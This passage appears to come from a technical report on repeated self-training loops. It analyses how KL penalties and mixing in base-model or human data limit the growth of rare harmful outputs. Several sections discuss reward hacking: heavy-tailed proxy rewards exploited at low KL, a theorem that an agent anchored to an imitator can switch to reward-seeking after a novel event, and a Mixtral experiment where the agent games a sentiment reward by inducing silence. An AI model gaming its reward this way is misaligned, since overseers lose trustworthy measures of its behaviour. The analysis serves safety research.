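f(x)/p(x) = κ·log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + constant.

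This design combines a fixed anchor in the loss with samples that come from the current model. The loop settles where training returns the same model that wrote the samples. At that point the filter keeps the top q of p's own outputs, so f(x)/p(x) is 1/q for kept outputs and 0 for the rest. The equation then says that the log density ratios of the two groups differ by 1/(qκ). Call the kept group's ratio H and the other group's ratio L, so that H = L·exp(1/(qκ)). The kept group has probability q under p and therefore q/H under the base model, and the rest has (1 − q)/L. These add up to 1, which gives the largest ratio:

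H = q + (1 − q)·exp(1/(qκ)).

So this penalty does stop the compounding, at a level that depends exponentially on 1/κ. For q = 0.1 and the harmful set at the top of the ranking:

| κ | Largest ratio in the long run | Harmful outputs in the long run | Mean rank after round 1 | Mean rank in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 134 | 1 in 750 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
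| 1 | 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

A κ of 4.2 limits the largest ratio to 10, the same cap as a single top-10-percent step, but halving κ raises the largest ratio to about 105. The right κ also depends on the filter. If developers keep only the top 5 percent and leave κ at 4.2, the largest ratio rises to 111.

The last two columns show a worse problem with this design. The mean rank is highest after the first round and then declines, while the largest ratio keeps growing toward its limit, which adds tail risk. In each round the filter keeps a thinner slice at the top of the ranking, because the previous round made that slice more common, and the penalty pulls everything outside the slice back toward the base model. Eventually a tenth of the outputs come from a tiny top slice, and the rest are close to ordinary base-model outputs. One quantilization step reaches a mean rank of 0.95 at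 the cap that this design needs κ = 4.2 to meet.

The calculation treats the ranking as continuous, so the top slice can become as thin as the formula requires. If a single answer already fills that slice, the ratio stops growing earlier. The result also applies only to KL(p‖p₀). Penalizing the reverse direction, KL(p₀‖p), is the same as mixing base-model samples into the training data and behaves differently.

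### What a KL budget permits

All of these caps assume that the solution has a particular form. Developers often control only the total KL from the base model, which is a weaker constraint. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note that implementations often adjust β during training to keep the KL near a target value. The optimizer can then distribute that KL across outputs in any way.

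Take a budget of 2.3 nats, which is the KL of one top-10-percent quantilization. Suppose a harmful event has a base probability of one in a million, and training raises it to a while scaling everything else down in proportion. The KL is

a·log(a/0.000001) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/0.999999).

At a = 0.2 the first term is 2.44 and the second is −0.18, for a total of 2.26 nats. The budget therefore allows the event to happen in about 20 percent of outputs, compared with 1 in 100,000 under quantilization at the same KL. Rarer events are only slightly safer, since an event with a base probability of one in a billion can still rise to about 13 percent.

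To hold the one-in-a-million event to a tenfold increase through KL alone, developers would need a KL limit of about 0.000014 nats, which would permit almost no training. Training to a KL target also removes the protection that a bounded reward gives when β is fixed. If the reward is 1 on the rare event and 0 elsewhere, a controller set to reach 2.3 nats will lower β to 0.08, where exp(Δ/β) is about 250,000. A fixed β of 0.43 would keep the event's probability at 1 in 100,000.

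The KL budget also applies to whole outputs. Training logs often list KL per token, but 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. That is enough to raise the probability of an event from 1 in 22,000 under the original model to 1.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Whether an optimizer would use its budget this way depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = X + V, where V is the true utility and X is the error, and show that the answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. A light tail falls off at least as fast as some exponential, as a normal distribution does. A heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential, as a power law does.

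By their Theorem 1, if a reward U is heavy-tailed under the base model P₀, then for any target average M and any small number ε, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL below ε. One can build such a distribution by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c. The average reward then rises by about c or more, and the KL is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P₀(U > t)). Under a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

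Suppose that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion base-model outputs. A model that produces them once in a thousand outputs has an average reward at least 10 points higher, at a KL of about 0.02 nats. A model that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs makes the same gain at a KL of about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

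The density ratio in the first case is a billion, so a cap of 10 on the ratio would rule out this policy, while a KL limit of 0.02 nats allows it. This is the clearest case for limiting the largest departure from the original model instead of the average one.

Theorem 2 shows that when tails are light, a limited KL limits the gain in the average, and the gain disappears as the KL goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems imply a failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the true utility is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, a model can have a very large proxy reward, almost no KL from the base model, and a true utility no better than the base model's.

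In this scenario the model is useless but does no harm on average, provided the true utility has a light tail. Theorem 1 applies to a hidden cost as well as to a reward, so if the harms in the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed, a model with a tiny KL divergence from the base model can still have arbitrarily large expected harm. The single-step bound holds however heavy the tail is, as long as the cost has a finite average under the base model.

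A fixed β does not help with a heavy-tailed reward either. The normalizing sum Z = E₀[exp(r/β)] is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no best solution, and training can always raise it by moving further into the reward's tail. By contrast, Theorem 4 shows that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

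Theorems 5 and 6 cover a model that has no KL penalty and keeps only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. Successive rounds of hard filtering do the same thing with a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. In that case, most outputs that pass a very high threshold do so because of an extreme error, and their utility is ordinary. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the utility has no upper limit, the average utility grows without limit. More rounds of filtering can therefore be useless or very productive, depending on how heavy the tail of the reward model's error is, which the average score does not show.

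Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked close to normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling on random tokens, where the plots were ambiguous. Sampling can't reach the far tail, so they also ran an automated attack to find high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama would produce it with a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1 percent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore found no sign of the extreme rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

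This is reassuring about two reward models from 2023, but the search covered very little of a space with more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The positive theorems assume that the error is independent of the utility, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but varies only when the utility is middling. Strict selection then picks middling outputs, because only they can have a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues also attribute Gao and co-authors' finding that true reward declines as models over-optimize small reward models to this kind of dependence.

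The negative theorems show that bad low-KL policies with high reward exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a plain penalty the KL and the reward will more likely both grow, which may still allow true utility to rise. They are more worried about implementations that hold the KL to a target. In their hypothetical, a model can adjust how good its normal answers are, how often it games the reward, and how badly. Once the average reward is large, the model can raise it further within a fixed KL by making the hacks more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

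A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the failure. Clipping is an easy way to bound the reward, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore very large gains and losses if its developers clipped its rewards. For a filter that uses only the order of the scores, the tail of the raw reward does not affect the cap, but it still determines whether the top-ranked outputs are good or only scored high by luck.

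### When the base model is an imitation

Every cap so far compares the trained model with the base model, which only predicts what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty toward such a predictor can fail even if the people it imitates are completely trustworthy.

Small KL divergences between successive distributions do not guarantee a small KL divergence between the first and last. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because its data cannot rule the action out. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is then very small. A trained model that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because the model sometimes takes an action the person never would. Training an imitator keeps the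 person's distribution close to the imitator's, but gives no guarantee about behaviour that the imitator adds.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof builds a twin for every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave:

1. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until some event that has never happened before, and from then on it pursues the reward.
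2. Writing the twin as a program takes only a little more code than the original, enough to describe the reward, the event and a search for high-reward actions. Its initial weight is therefore smaller by a fixed factor.
3. Until the event happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives a fixed share of its probability to a switch into reward-seeking. A reinforcement learner can make that switch certain by paying its KL cost once, and after that its behaviour matches the twin's at almost no extra cost.

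The KL divergence added by the switch depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, not on how safe the people were or how long the model goes on acting afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They argue that an agent allowed enough KL divergence could wait for something new and then pursue its reward without restraint.

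Researchers tested part of this on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, an unmodified Mixtral played the student, and a sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1. A constant KL penalty per token failed because either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the 256-token conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

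With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and because empty turns are short, more rewards fit into the conversation. The agent used most of the KL at the start, to establish the pattern of mutual silence, and little afterwards. With 10 nats it followed the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the KL per token was lower.

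The constant penalty probably failed once the agent found its strategy because rewards add up over a conversation. The cap exp(Δ/β) depends on the range Δ of the total reward, and a 256-token conversation has room for many replies, so Δ can be many times the range of a single sentiment score. Heavy tails can't explain this result, because the sentiment score is bounded.

The evidence for the theory is partial. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. Their experiment supports the claim that a reinforcement learner can steer an imitator into a simple, unlikely pattern for a small one-time KL penalty. It does not test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour in general is simple, since silence was a simple strategy for unrelated reasons. The failure it produced, a silent teacher, was also mild. The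 claim that the agent departed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral rests on an estimate, not a measurement, that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way.

The argument also affects the single-step bound, which multiplies the base model's own failure rate, including failures that no human in its data ever committed. But a ratio cap can be much stricter than a KL budget. If the base model gives a switch to reward-seeking a probability of 1 in 22,000, a ratio cap of 10 keeps that probability to at most 1 in 2,200, while a KL budget of 10 nats can let the switch become certain.

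Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the data still make plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability it asks a human for help. With high probability, the set includes the true human distribution. In that case the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, and any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the human. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

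They also show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of the gap between two distributions, would be worse than limiting KL. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

### Current practice

The clearest recent evidence for keeping a model close to a fixed reference comes from image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two reference models. The first is a moving average of recent models, which keeps the reward signal accurate. The second is the pretrained model, and a KL penalty toward it limits long-run drift. The penalty is stronger on high-reward samples, where the model is most likely to exploit the reward. When they let the moving average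 follow the current model quickly, the KL from the pretrained model became large and unstable, and a model rewarded for legible text ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds.

They also compare methods on a reward for composing objects correctly and check the results with image-quality scores that none of the methods used in training. Flow-GRPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method for the same kind of model.

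| | Training reward | Aesthetic score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 |

The KL penalty did not lower Flow-GRPO's training reward, and it recovered most of the lost quality. These results are averages over typical prompts, so they don't show whether rare outputs stayed rare. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty slowed training, which is one reason developers weaken it.

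The KL penalty is also hard to compute for diffusion models. Anil and colleagues point out that the probability of a finished image is intractable, so practitioners either ignore the KL term or use a looser substitute that sums the drift over every denoising step. They report that, in earlier work, ignoring the term made large-scale training unstable and the substitute gave poor results. Fine-tuning on accepted samples from a fixed reference avoids the calculation, because the filter imposes the penalty implicitly.

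Reasoning training has often dropped the KL penalty. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) list several 2025 projects that improved performance with the penalty's weight, β, set to zero, and others that kept the penalty, including the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In their own runs on mathematics problems with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, lowering β to rely more on the task reward gave better and more stable results. They associate the penalty mainly with tasks that have no checkable answer, where reward hacking is the larger concern, and they note that pure reward maximization can collapse onto a few responses.

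Developers of reasoning models drop the penalty because it limits how much a model can improve on problems it rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.43, the setting that guarantees a ratio of at most 10, the best policy solves the problem in 17 percent of attempts. With no penalty, the best policy solves the problem every time. Any safeguard that limits the ratio to 10 has the same effect, because it keeps a 2 percent success rate from rising above 20 percent.

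Sessa and colleagues instead keep a penalty but let its anchor follow the model during training. They train each model to imitate the best of two samples from the anchor and add a further KL penalty toward it. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, both the reward and the KL from the original model rose steadily throughout training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed anchor drifted less and gained less reward as β increased. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to commit to a level of regularization. But no setting in the method fixes where the drift ends, which is a problem for anyone who wants to limit the largest density ratio.

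Sessa and colleagues found that updating the anchor a little at every step, as a running average, gave the same reward as resetting it every 50 steps, with noticeably lower KL from the original model. Increasing the extra penalty also slowed the drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. Google used the method to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Under exact optimization, though, a stronger penalty toward a moving anchor only makes each step smaller, and enough steps still lead to the highest-scoring outputs.

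## Mixing base-model or human data into each round

Replay ties the loop to the original model through the training data, whereas a KL penalty does so through the training objective. In every round, developers train on a mixture of filtered model outputs and reference data, either unfiltered base-model samples or human-written text. Replay is easy to add to an existing loop and doesn't require computing an output's probability under two models. It can limit the density ratio for any number of rounds, but only if filtered outputs make up a smaller fraction of the mixture than most developers would choose.

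### The recursion and its threshold

Let s be the self-generated share, the fraction of a round's training data that is filtered model output, and let f_t be the distribution of the outputs that pass the filter when p_t writes the samples. Under exact fit, with base-model samples as the reference, the next model is

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s)·p₀(x) + s·f_t(x).

By the counting argument for a single round, f_t(x) is at most p_t(x)/q. Dividing by p₀(x) and writing R_t for the largest density ratio after round t gives

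R_{t+1} ≤ (1 − s) + s·R_t/q.

Each round multiplies the old ratio by s/q and adds 1 − s. If s is below q, the multiplier is below 1, and the ratio approaches the level at which the two effects balance:

R* = (1 − s)/(1 − s/q).

The ratio starts at 1, which is below R*. If it is at most R* in one round, it is at most (1 − s) + s·R*/q = R* in the next. The cap therefore holds after any number of rounds and for any scoring rule, including one that changes between rounds.

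At s = q nothing damps the old ratio, and each round can add up to 1 − q. With q = 0.1 the largest ratio could be 91 after 100 rounds. Above that point the ratio can grow by a factor of about s/q per round. In the worked example, where the filter keeps the top tenth and the harmful set is the top 0.00001 of the ranking, the long-run results are:

| Filtered share of training data (s) | Harmful outputs in the long run | Increase over the base model | Mean rank in the long run |
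|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 in 100,000 | 1.9 times | 0.524 |
| 9.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times | 0.545 |
| 9.9% | 1 in 1,110 | 90 times | 0.549 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 20,000 times | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 50,000 times | 0.75 |

The jump between 9.9 and 20 percent comes from crossing the threshold at s = q. An even split between filtered and reference data puts s at five times that threshold. The harmful share is then 5.5 in 100,000 after the first round, 28 after the second and 140 after the third. It reaches 3.5 percent in round 5 and 17.6 percent in round 6. Harmful outputs then fill the whole kept tenth, so from round 7 on they make up the entire filtered half of the training data, and the model produces them half the time.

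Above the threshold, reference data still keeps the harmful share from exceeding s plus the small amount that comes from the reference. Without replay, the share reaches 100 percent. A ceiling of 50 percent is of little use, though, for a harm that starts at 1 in 100,000.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a version of this cap for soft choice among K samples. They describe the mixture by λ, the ratio of filtered to reference data, so that s = λ/(1 + λ). Their Theorem 2.4 says that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence of p_t from the reference is at most −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) in every round. The proof first shows that

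p_t(x)/p₀(x) ≤ 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), for every output x,

and then takes an average of the logarithm. Substituting s and q = 1/K turns this expression into R*, and the condition on λ into s < q. The pointwise inequality is much stronger than the theorem it supports. At a cap of 10, for example, the theorem guarantees a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats, a budget that by itself would let a one-in-a-million event happen in about a fifth of all outputs. The intermediate step rules this out.

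*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives the same threshold while allowing for raters who disagree with each other and make noisy choices. If the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, the loop converges at a geometric rate to a single distribution, whatever model it starts from. To see why the threshold is the same, suppose paired draws from two models match with probability 1 − d. All K draws then match with probability at least 1 − Kd, and raters who see the same candidates make the same choice, so the filtered outputs differ with probability at most Kd. Mixing in reference data reduces this to sKd, where s is the share of filtered outputs in the mix. If s is below 1/K, the two models get closer in every round.

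For a loop in which users pick one of four pictures, reference data has to make up more than 75 percent of each round's training mix. Zhao and colleagues also show that without reference data, a small change in the reward can completely change where the loop ends up, because only the top-scoring outputs survive. Above the threshold, such changes have only small effects.

Pass/fail filters have no threshold. If the filter keeps every correct solution and the model solves a problem at rate a, round 1 produces a model that is right with probability s + (1 − s)·a, so each correct solution becomes (1 − s) + s/a times more likely. Later rounds change nothing, as without replay, but this ratio can still be large. For a problem with a 2 percent success rate, a half-and-half mixture makes every correct solution 25.5 times more likely, including those with bad reasoning. Keeping the ratio at 10 would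 require a filtered share s of about 18 percent.

In all of these cases, each prompt needs its own mix of reference and self-generated data. If developers take the reference data from other prompts or from general text, the self-generated share for the prompts in the loop is effectively 1, and the recursion gives no limit.

### The price of matching one quantilization

A single selection step caps the ratio at 1/q. For the loop to have the same cap, R* must be at most 1/q, which simplifies to

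s ≤ q/(1 + q).

The mix needs 1/q reference examples for each filtered example. At q = 0.1, this means s = 1/11, or about 91 percent reference data.

The loop then gets far less reward for the same risk. Its mean rank settles at 0.545, compared with 0.95 for one round of quantilization, so it gains only a tenth as much over the base model's 0.50. Ten of every eleven training examples are ordinary base-model outputs with an average rank of 0.50, so even a filter that passed only perfect outputs could not raise the mean above 10/11 × 0.5 + 1/11, which is also 0.545.

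Both models make their most favored outputs ten times likelier, but they do this for different numbers of outputs. Quantilization does it for the whole top tenth of the ranking, which then takes up all of the probability. In the long run, the loop does it for only the top 1 percent, and everything else keeps about 91 percent of its original probability. The same few outputs might pass the filter in every round, so the share of filtered data must be small enough to keep them under the cap even then. As a result, any single round uses almost none of the allowed increase.

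Extra rounds also barely raise the mean rank. It is already 0.541 after round 1, when the largest ratio is only 1.8. All later rounds together add less than 0.005 to the rank, while the largest ratio rises more than fivefold. A developer who can use 91 percent reference data would do better to stop after one round, or to quantilize the base model once without mixing.

Hidden effects are no better. In the earlier example of equal hidden harms and benefits, one quantilization lowered the average hidden effect from 0 to −100. If the harmful outputs are the top 1 percent of the ranking, the loop with 91 percent reference data ends at −91, because it preserves most of the benefit but multiplies the harm just as much.

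A gentler filter recovers much of the lost reward. For any cap C, the largest allowed share is s = (C − 1)/(C/q − 1), which grows as the filter keeps more. For a cap of 10:

| Kept fraction (q) | Allowed filtered share (s) | Mean rank in the long run | Rounds until the largest ratio reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.545 | about 23 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.725 | about 41 |
| 0.9 | 89% | 0.905 | about 200 |
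| One quantilization at 0.1 | – | 0.95 | – |

As the filter gets gentler, the loop's final model approaches the quantilizer. Replay nearly restores the single-step bound at full value only in this setting, but it takes hundreds of training runs to match what one round of ten draws per example gives directly. It also leaves little margin, because at q = 0.9, raising the filtered share from 89 to 90 percent puts the loop exactly on the threshold and removes the cap.

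### Replay as a KL penalty in the other direction

Mixing data is equivalent to adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. The loss on the mixture is

−s·Σ f(x)·log p(x) − (1 − s)·Σ p₀(x)·log p(x).

The second sum differs from KL(p₀‖p) only by a term that doesn't depend on p. Dividing by s shows that training minimizes

−Σ f(x)·log p(x) + κ·KL(p₀‖p), with κ = (1 − s)/s.

The 91 percent setting corresponds to κ = 10, and an even split to κ = 1. This penalty, KL(p₀‖p), reverses the direction of the usual KL(p‖p₀) and penalizes different changes. It averages over the base model's outputs, so it becomes infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any of them. It barely penalizes new behaviour, because outputs that are rare under the base model carry almost no weight.

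The two directions of KL can give very different values. In the half-and-half loop from the worked example, the final model produces harmful outputs half the time, yet KL(p₀‖p) is only about 0.7 nats, because every ordinary output keeps at least half its original probability. The usual direction, KL(p‖p₀), is about 5 nats. In any loop with replay, KL(p₀‖p) is at most log(1/(1 − s)), however harmful the model becomes, so a low value is not evidence that the loop is mild.

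The replay penalty is better at preventing forgetting. Every output keeps at least a fraction 1 − s of its base probability, in every round and for any filter, so a hidden benefit that the proxy scores badly also keeps at least that fraction of its base level. The form of the KL(p‖p₀) penalty in the fine-tuning loss doesn't guarantee this, although the two designs agree once the loop settles. For the same filter and the same cap, both end with a top slice at the cap and everything else reduced in equal proportion, which is why both had a mean rank of 0.545 at a cap of 10. If developers choose a weak setting, the KL(p‖p₀) penalty still leads to a finite cap, though possibly a huge one, whereas replay has no cap when κ is below 1/q − 1.

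The best-known use of replay in language models was for this protective effect. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, reinforcement learning on human preferences lowered scores on some standard language benchmarks. Mixing in updates on pretraining text largely reversed the losses while reducing reward only slightly. Raising the KL penalty instead lowered reward more and did not fully restore the scores. This fits the analysis, since pretraining text protects the abilities it exercises, while a KL penalty on the answers restrains every change, wanted or not. But the comparison measured average performance on known tasks. Pretraining text also contains no answers to the prompts in the loop, so it could not have limited the density ratio on those prompts.

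Ferbach and colleagues prove that replay doesn't stop the reward from improving. In their Theorem 2.3, the average of e^r after any number of rounds exceeds its value under the reference by at least

s(1 − s)²·((K − 1)/K)·Var[e^r]/e^(r*),

where the variance is that of the reference and r* is the highest reward. The guaranteed gain is largest when a third of the data is filtered, and in the long run the factor s(1 − s)² improves to s(1 − s). The theorem needs no condition on K, so it applies both below and above the threshold. A loop can therefore have a guaranteed gain in proxy reward and no guaranteed limit on rare outputs.

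### Replacing old data or accumulating it

Developers who add reference data must also decide whether to keep the filtered outputs of earlier rounds. The recursion above replaces them each round, but developers could instead add each new batch to a growing dataset. Ferbach and colleagues show in Lemma A.6 that, without a filter, a model retrained on data from all earlier rounds with fixed relative weights stops changing immediately.

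With a filter it keeps changing, only more slowly. Suppose the dataset starts with one batch of base-model samples, and each round adds an equal batch of filtered outputs from the latest model. After k rounds the reference is one batch out of k + 1, and the worst-case ratio follows

R_k = R_{k−1}·(k + 1/q)/(k + 1).

With q = 0.1, the ratio is 5.5 after one round, 22 after two, 71.5 after three and 200 after four, compared with 10,000 after four rounds of full replacement without reference data. Growth is slower because the old batches, which were selected from milder models, dilute the new one. The ratio still grows every round because the multiplier stays above 1, but the growth is polynomial instead of exponential, eventually in proportion to k⁹ at this filter setting.

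In the worked example, harmful outputs reach 1 in 500 after four rounds and about 17 percent after ten. By round ten they fill every new batch, and from round 18 onward they make up more than half of all outputs. The mean rank after four rounds is 0.89, and a single quantilization does better on both mean rank and the rate of harmful outputs.

Accumulation works better when developers hold the reference share fixed and accumulate only the filtered part. The cap R* then still applies whenever s is below q, and above that threshold the ratio grows polynomially. Accumulating old outputs therefore slows a loop that is over the threshold but doesn't move the threshold.

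A third option is to use the current model's own unfiltered samples as the reference, which is tempting because developers generate them anyway in order to filter them. Every round then becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s)·p_t(x) + s·f_t(x),

and the ratio can grow by a factor of 1 − s + s/q each time. At the 91 percent setting this factor is 1.8, so the largest ratio can be nearly 400 after ten rounds. The mixing weakens each step, but the reference moves with the model, and the effect resembles that of a KL penalty with a moving anchor.

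### Human data as the reference

If the reference is text that people wrote, with distribution d, the cap applies relative to d. For s below q, induction on the recursion gives

p_t(x) ≤ R*·d(x) + (s/q)^t·p₀(x).

The base model's contribution shrinks to s/q of its previous size each round, so eventually only the human reference matters. This is an improvement if the human reference is safer than the base model. Some failures occur in the base model but never in the human data, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitators, and under exact fit their rate falls toward zero. At q = 0.1 and s = 0.05, a behaviour that the base model shows once in 1,000 answers falls below one in a million after ten rounds, even if the filter favours it every time.

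The reference can also be more harmful than the starting model. This happens when the loop starts from a model already trained to refuse dangerous requests and the human data come from ordinary web text. Each round then pulls the model back toward the reference.

Human data are also expensive. Matching the single-step bound at q = 0.1 takes ten human answers for every filtered one, on the same prompts. A loop that trains on 10,000 filtered answers per round would need 100,000 human answers, which defeats the usual reason for running the loop. Base-model samples require only computation, and developers can generate fresh ones in every round.

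Human data may also contain model outputs. Ferbach and colleagues point to earlier work that found generated images in LAION-5B, a large web dataset used to train image generators. They note that many such images have already passed through selection, as in their Midjourney example. In the recursion, contamination of this kind moves part of the reference into the self-generated share. If a fraction c of the "human" data is filtered output from the same loop, the effective share is

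s′ = s + (1 − s)·c.

At the 91 percent setting, s′ reaches the threshold when filtered output makes up 1 percent of the reference (c = 0.01). Half a percent raises the cap from 10 to about 20. Unfiltered output from the loop has a smaller effect, and it reaches the threshold at 10 percent contamination. The reference can contain more filtered output if the share of filtered data in each round is lower. With s = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the cap holds until filtered output makes up about 5 percent of the reference.

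Base-model samples that developers generate and store before the first round avoid this problem, provided that nobody regenerates them later from an updated model.

### Experiments with mixed data

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their classifier-confidence experiment on CIFAR-10 with real images mixed in. They set λ to 1/2, so each round's training images were one third filtered and two thirds real. The ten classes kept nearly equal shares, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. FID, a standard measure of the distance between sets of generated and real images, varied much less than it did without real data.

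It is unclear whether their theorem covers this run. With λ = 1/2, its condition requires K below 3, so K would have to be 2. The paper doesn't give K, but it reports keeping 2,500 of 50,000 generated images, which suggests K = 20. The condition would then require λ below 1/19, so filtered data could make up no more than 5 percent of the mix. The figure of 2,500 may be a misprint, since a later paper with a very similar design keeps 25,000 of 50,000. If so, K is 2, the condition holds, and the cap is 2.

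If K was 20, the run stayed stable even though it was far from meeting the theorem's condition. The theorem assumes the largest multiplier that K samples allow, which common outputs never get. A group that makes up a tenth of all outputs can become at most ten times as common in one round, and to run away in this experiment its share would have to more than triple. A classifier that is confident about most images gives no class that large an advantage. An output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can get the full multiplier, but a sample of 50,000 images would contain it only 0.5 times on average. The experiment therefore shows that mixing prevents visible collapse, but it doesn't test what happens to rare outputs.

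Their experiments on two-dimensional data used pairwise choice (K = 2) with equal amounts of real and filtered data, which is the threshold at which the theorem gives no bound. The recursion still limits the ratio to 3.5 over the five rounds they ran. The models stayed stable and put more density in the high-reward regions, consistent with both theorems.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, tested what happens when some of the users selecting the data are hostile. In their scenario, a company pays users to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform so that the competitor's next model will be worse. Simulated users ranked the CIFAR-10 classes in a fixed order and scored images from 10 for the favourite class, aeroplanes, down to 1. In each round a diffusion model generated 50,000 images, and the simulated users chose 25,000 for training.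 The attackers could reverse 20 percent of the preference comparisons.

Without an attack, the model made more and more aeroplanes. When the attackers reversed comparisons at random, the favourite classes still did reasonably well, although results varied a lot between runs. When they chose the comparisons by optimization, so that the learned reward opposed the users' real one, the model eventually produced mostly the classes that users liked least. In a one-round comparison, the average score was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 with the targeted attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so one round of attack roughly cancelled the benefit of selection.

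Wei and Zhang then mixed real images into the attacked loop in varying amounts. The real data moved the class proportions back toward those of the real dataset, but the model didn't return to what users preferred. They conclude that a limited amount of real data is not a sufficient defence. The reason is that, by their Lemma 3.4, the expected reward is guaranteed to exceed that of the real data only if the attackers' reward is positively correlated with the users'.

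This is less discouraging for a developer who mainly wants to limit harm. The recursion holds no matter who does the filtering, so when s is below q, even a filter that attackers control completely cannot push any output above R* times its reference probability. Replay can therefore limit the damage even if it doesn't restore the benefit. Wei and Zhang measured class shares and average reward, which would not show whether a rare output approached this limit.

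*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes also change. After each round, their preference vector moves a little toward the average features of the model's current output. Without reference data, the theory predicts lock-in, where an item that starts with a large enough advantage takes over the output and users come to prefer it. With enough reference data, there is one equilibrium, which the loop reaches from any starting point.

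Their main experiment ran for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. With no real data, a loop whose users initially preferred aeroplanes went from about 10 percent aeroplanes to more than 95 percent, and one whose users initially preferred cats moved toward cats. With 90 percent real data, both loops stayed near equal class proportions and ended in similar states. They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles covering four topics, and report that the text experiments support the theory too.

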